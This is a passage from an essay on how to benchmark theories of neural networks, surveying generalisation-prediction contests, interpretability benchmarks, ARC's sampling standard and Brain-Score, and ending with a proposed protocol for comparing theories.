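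The hidden tasks seem to have made a difference. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists the leading methods' scores on six of the eight tasks. The runners-up measured how well a network coped with altered versions of its training images. The winners measured how tightly a network's internal representations of each class cluster together, and combined this with its accuracy on blended training images. On the four tasks open to entrants during development, the runners-up's method averaged 39 points and the winners' best method averaged 24. On the two hidden tasks in the list, the order reversed, with 13 points for the runners-up and 18 for the winners.

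Zhang and colleagues then beat the top three teams on four of the six tasks without looking inside the networks. They trained a GAN, a type of network that generates new images resembling its training data, and measured how accurately each competition network classified the generated images. They left out the other two tasks because the GAN did not train well on them. They knew of no theory that fully explains why the method works. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) point out in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the method does not link any characteristic of a network to its ability to generalise.

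Dziugaite and colleagues had already described the extreme case, which is testing a network on held-out data. This is the most accurate way to predict the network's error, but it doesn't explain the error or carry over to any other network. A contest between theories should therefore include methods that predict without explaining as baselines. A theory that predicts less accurately than a GAN may still be right about the mechanism, but developers who only want to predict the error have no reason to use it.

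The scoring rule also ignored whether a measure ranked networks in the right order. The organisers scored each measure by how much information it gives about which of two networks generalises better, once some of the training settings are known. A measure that ranked every pair backwards would therefore score as well as a perfect one. In the 2019 study, the spectral bound had a higher score of this kind than the other norm-based measures, although it usually gave the wrong order. The rule can identify measures that are related to generalisation, but it is too lenient for testing a theory that predicts the direction of the relationship.

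Mouton and colleagues did improve a hypothesis by using the competition's networks. A network's margin on an image is the distance to the nearest altered image that it would classify differently. For most tasks, the ordinary margin did not predict the generalisation gap, although one would expect networks with larger margins to generalise better. The researchers suspected that the nearest altered image often differs in some irrelevant way, such as in the border pixels of handwritten digits, which are black in every training example. They measured margins again using only the three to eight directions in which the training images varied most. They developed this new measure without using the hidden tasks, and it was highly competitive with the best methods.

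### What later tests found

Sharpness, the most successful idea of 2019, predicted generalisation poorly in newer networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues examined 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mainly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the set-up. In several cases, sharper networks did better on images unlike those in their training data.

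Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested measures by changing training in ways that hardly affect a network's performance. They trained a 50-layer image network with Adam, a common training method. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm on small training sets from around 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed. A measure derived from one of the best-known bounds was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder.

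They want anyone who proposes a measure to publish three checks: how it responds to changes in the learning rate and training method, whether it is higher for harder datasets, and whether it stabilizes once the network has no training errors left. A measure based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data did well on the second check. But Zhang and Louis calculate it with an infinite-width approximation that leaves out feature learning, and it can't reflect the effect of changing the training method, so it is stable partly because it omits factors that sometimes matter.

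The most encouraging result comes from *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026). The team suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and complexity in one formula. Two such formulas had averaged only 0.36 and 0.40 in the 2019 study. Cheng and colleagues kept the two measures separate and made a prediction only when one network was lower than another on both. They then counted how often these predictions were wrong. Random guesses would be wrong about half the time.

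The best results came from measuring sharpness with fairly large shifts of the weights and complexity by the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples. One such pair of measures gave wrong predictions 1.5 to 3.4% of the time in four set-ups on CIFAR-10, and 9.4% of the time for a vision transformer. The size of the shifts mattered a great deal. In one set-up, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, larger shifts cut the error rate from 49.5% to 3.4%.

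The same pair of measures was wrong 31% of the time for one type of network, a wide image network without batch normalisation (a common step that rescales activations). The method also makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. And since Cheng and colleagues compared 16 pairs of measures on the same networks, the best pair still needs to be tested on networks that weren't used to choose it. Their results do suggest that combining two quantities into a single score can make a theory look worse than it is.

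### Benchmarks for interpretability

The measures of generalisation come fairly directly from theories. Benchmarks in mechanistic interpretability, however, mostly test methods, and a method can fail even if the theory behind it is right.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with two tracks, four tasks and five language networks. In the first track, a method has to find a circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter most for a task. The organisers score circuits of many sizes by how faithfully they reproduce the full network's behaviour, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a contest that used the benchmark. In the second track, a method has to locate a variable in the activations, such as one an algorithm for the task would use. The organisers then change the variable there and check whether the network's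 behaviour changes as expected.

On the second track, distributed alignment search, which uses examples labelled with a variable to find the directions that encode it, did best in Mueller and colleagues' own tests. The features found by sparse autoencoders, which get no such labels, were no better than individual neurons. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts and of steering what a language network writes, and its results were also unfavourable to sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the network best. For detection, subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it worked better than sparse autoencoders.

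*SAEBench* (2025) contains a wider set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One checks whether a few of an autoencoder's components are enough to identify a concept, such as a person's profession. Another checks whether researchers can use the components to make a network unlearn something. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes these tests as proxies for how well the components match meaningful features. Researchers can't measure this directly because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language network.

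They can measure it in networks with a known mechanism. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. These weights look quite unlike those that training produces, so Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues made InterpBench (2024), a set of transformers with more realistic weights, trained to use a specified circuit.

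Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, did something similar for features. They consider benchmarks on real language networks too noisy to show which autoencoder design is better, so they generate artificial activations in which every feature is a direction by construction. They make the features overlap and correlate as they might in a real network. An autoencoder design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network. One design exploited the noise from the overlap to reproduce the activations more accurately without learning the true features, so a test of reproduction accuracy alone would have mistaken this for progress.

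Sparse autoencoders' low scores on *MIB* and *AxBench* are weak evidence against the theory of linear features, because autoencoders also have trouble with artificial data where the theory holds. Suppose they would fail a certain test 80% of the time if the theory were true and 95% of the time if it were false. A failure would then lower the odds of the theory by only 16%. If a method missed known linear features just 5% of the time, and still failed 95% of the time if the theory were false, its failure on a real network would cut the odds by a factor of 19. Distributed alignment search also looks for directions, so its success slightly supports the theory.

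High scores also need careful interpretation. In the BlackboxNLP contest, nonlinear methods did substantially better at locating variables. This could be because networks store some variables nonlinearly, or because the methods are so flexible that they could match an algorithm even to a network with random weights. The organisers would have to run the same methods on untrained networks to distinguish these explanations. Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, which is a small success for ensembles.

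### A common score from sampling

None of these benchmarks could compare a theory of learning dynamics with an account of circuits. ARC has proposed a standard for its own work that might make this possible. To estimate how a network behaves on average, people normally run it on a random sample of inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is that, for any type of network, it is possible to find a method that uses the weights to make this estimate at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. In its basic form, the principle is about the average over networks with random weights.

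The method must never assume that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. ARC illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If a researcher checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 qualify, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's alternative starts by presuming that each number has an even chance of qualifying, independently of the others. The checks then provide information only about the 1,000 numbers checked, so the overall estimate is 50.000002%. This estimate is much better, but only because the presumption is a good one for prime factors.

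ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network with random weights and random inputs. The algorithm calculates how the average, spread and other statistics of the activations change from one layer to the next. Training adds structure that makes such calculations go wrong, so ARC plans to give the algorithm a description of that structure as "advice".

A theory of networks could supply this advice. In a contest, one team might describe a circuit, and another might describe the features that a theory of learning dynamics predicts. The organisers could then compare how much each description improved the estimate for the same amount of computation. Vague advice would not improve the estimate, and a description that took longer to use than sampling would lose. ARC has not proposed such a contest, but its standard would allow one.

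Shared benchmarks face large obstacles. ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of structure, and according to the post describing its plans, continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has no clear definition of which estimates count as mechanistic. The persona account would be hard to enter in a shared benchmark because it does not translate into a calculation on weights.

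The scoring rule would also need care, because scoring the difference between the estimated and true failure rates could reward an entrant who knows nothing about the network. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a million. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs has a root-mean-square error of 10 in a million, while always answering "never" gives an error of only 1 in a million. The organisers could prevent this by including networks with very different failure rates and scoring the ratio between the estimate and the true rate.

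### What a high score can hide

Neuroscientists have argued for years about a benchmark of this kind. Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks image-recognition networks by how well they match the primate visual system. The researchers use a network's activations to predict how neurons will respond to new images, and compare the network's mistakes with those of people and monkeys.

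"Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision", by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argued that a high benchmark score does not show that a network sees in the way people do. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could predict the responses of a brain that recognises them by their outline. Researchers can separate shape from texture with a picture of a cat that has an elephant's skin. People tend to see a cat, while many networks answer "elephant". Bowers and colleagues wanted more controlled experiments of this kind and less reliance on predicting responses to large sets of images.

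In their reply, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2023) agree that a good account of vision must explain designed experiments as well as natural images. They see networks as a language for stating hypotheses, so one network's failure counts against one hypothesis and helps researchers build the next. Unlike psychological theories, networks also perform real visual tasks and give a testable prediction for any image.

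The reply defends the use of networks to study vision well, but it does not justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. The two sides largely agree that the remedy is to test cases where different mechanisms give different answers. Golan, Kriegeskorte and P. C. Raju had already done this in 2020 by showing people images designed to make two networks disagree. A benchmark for theories of networks should select its questions in the same way, since everyday tasks would not distinguish the search account from the persona account.

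Peter Gleckler, Karl Taylor and Charles Doutriaux showed in 2008 that a climate model's rank varied considerably from one variable to the next, and the scores in ClimateBench v2 follow the same pattern. A single ranking therefore depends on how much weight the organisers give each variable. Suppose one theory scores 0.9 on loss curves and 0.2 on interventions, and another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.55 to 0.50. If interventions count double, the second wins by 0.50 to 0.43.

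Rankings also change how people build their models. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, an essay on the IPCC's treatment of the hot models, warns that developers will adjust their models to whatever score determines their rank. A model with a poor formula for clouds but many adjustable constants may then outscore a sounder one, because its errors cancel. The essay suggests minimum standards on several measures, so that developers gain nothing by improving a score that already meets the standard.

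Theorists could adjust theories of networks in the same way, by adding an assumption for each result that doesn't fit. Minimum standards would reduce the incentive to do this but would not help researchers choose between two theories that met them. Hidden test cases address the problem more directly because nobody can adjust a theory to results they haven't seen.

### A minimum protocol

The design below, for an intercomparison of theories of neural networks, is a synthesis of the cases above and not an existing proposal.

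| Part | What the organisers would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Common networks | Release a set of networks with their training data, settings and checkpoints (copies saved during training), including some with known mechanisms and some untrained | Teams test theories on networks of their own choosing, or credit a network with a computation that the method performs |
| Registered predictions | Collect each team's predictions, its reasoning and the limits of its theory before anyone sees the results | Theorists add assumptions afterwards |
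| Hidden networks | Keep some networks private until the deadline, including a type that is not in the public set | A lead on familiar networks disappears on new ones |
| Simple baselines | Enter sampling, a forecast of no change and a method like the GAN | A high score may need no theory |
| Separate scores | Publish a score for each question, with the worst result beside the average and the share of questions each team answered | One number hides failures and depends on arbitrary weights |
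| Public archive | Keep the predictions, results and weights available | Nobody can recheck a failed theory with better measurements |

In a small first round, teams could predict how the timing of a transition changes when a network's starting weights are ten times smaller, which would separate the feature-learning theories from singular learning theory. They might also predict what a network does after researchers replace the activations that seem to represent its goal. Teams would give probabilities for outcomes the organisers had defined beforehand, so that those working from a verbal account, such as the persona account, could take part as well as those with a mathematical one.

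A few university groups could run the part with small networks now, since training them takes little computing power. The organisers of the 2020 competition came from Google, Microsoft, a smaller AI company and two universities, so there is a precedent for companies and universities cooperating. Large networks would be harder to include, because often only the company that trained a network has its checkpoints and training data, and that company may favour one of the theories. An independent body, such as a government AI security institute or a non-profit evaluator, could hold the hidden networks and do the scoring.

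The organisers would also need to pay people to derive predictions, or at least make them co-authors, because deriving the predictions would be most of the work. CMIP's advice to try a new experiment on one model first would also be worth following. If two supporters of the same theory can't agree on what the theory predicts when given a question, the organisers should rewrite the question before sending it to everyone else.
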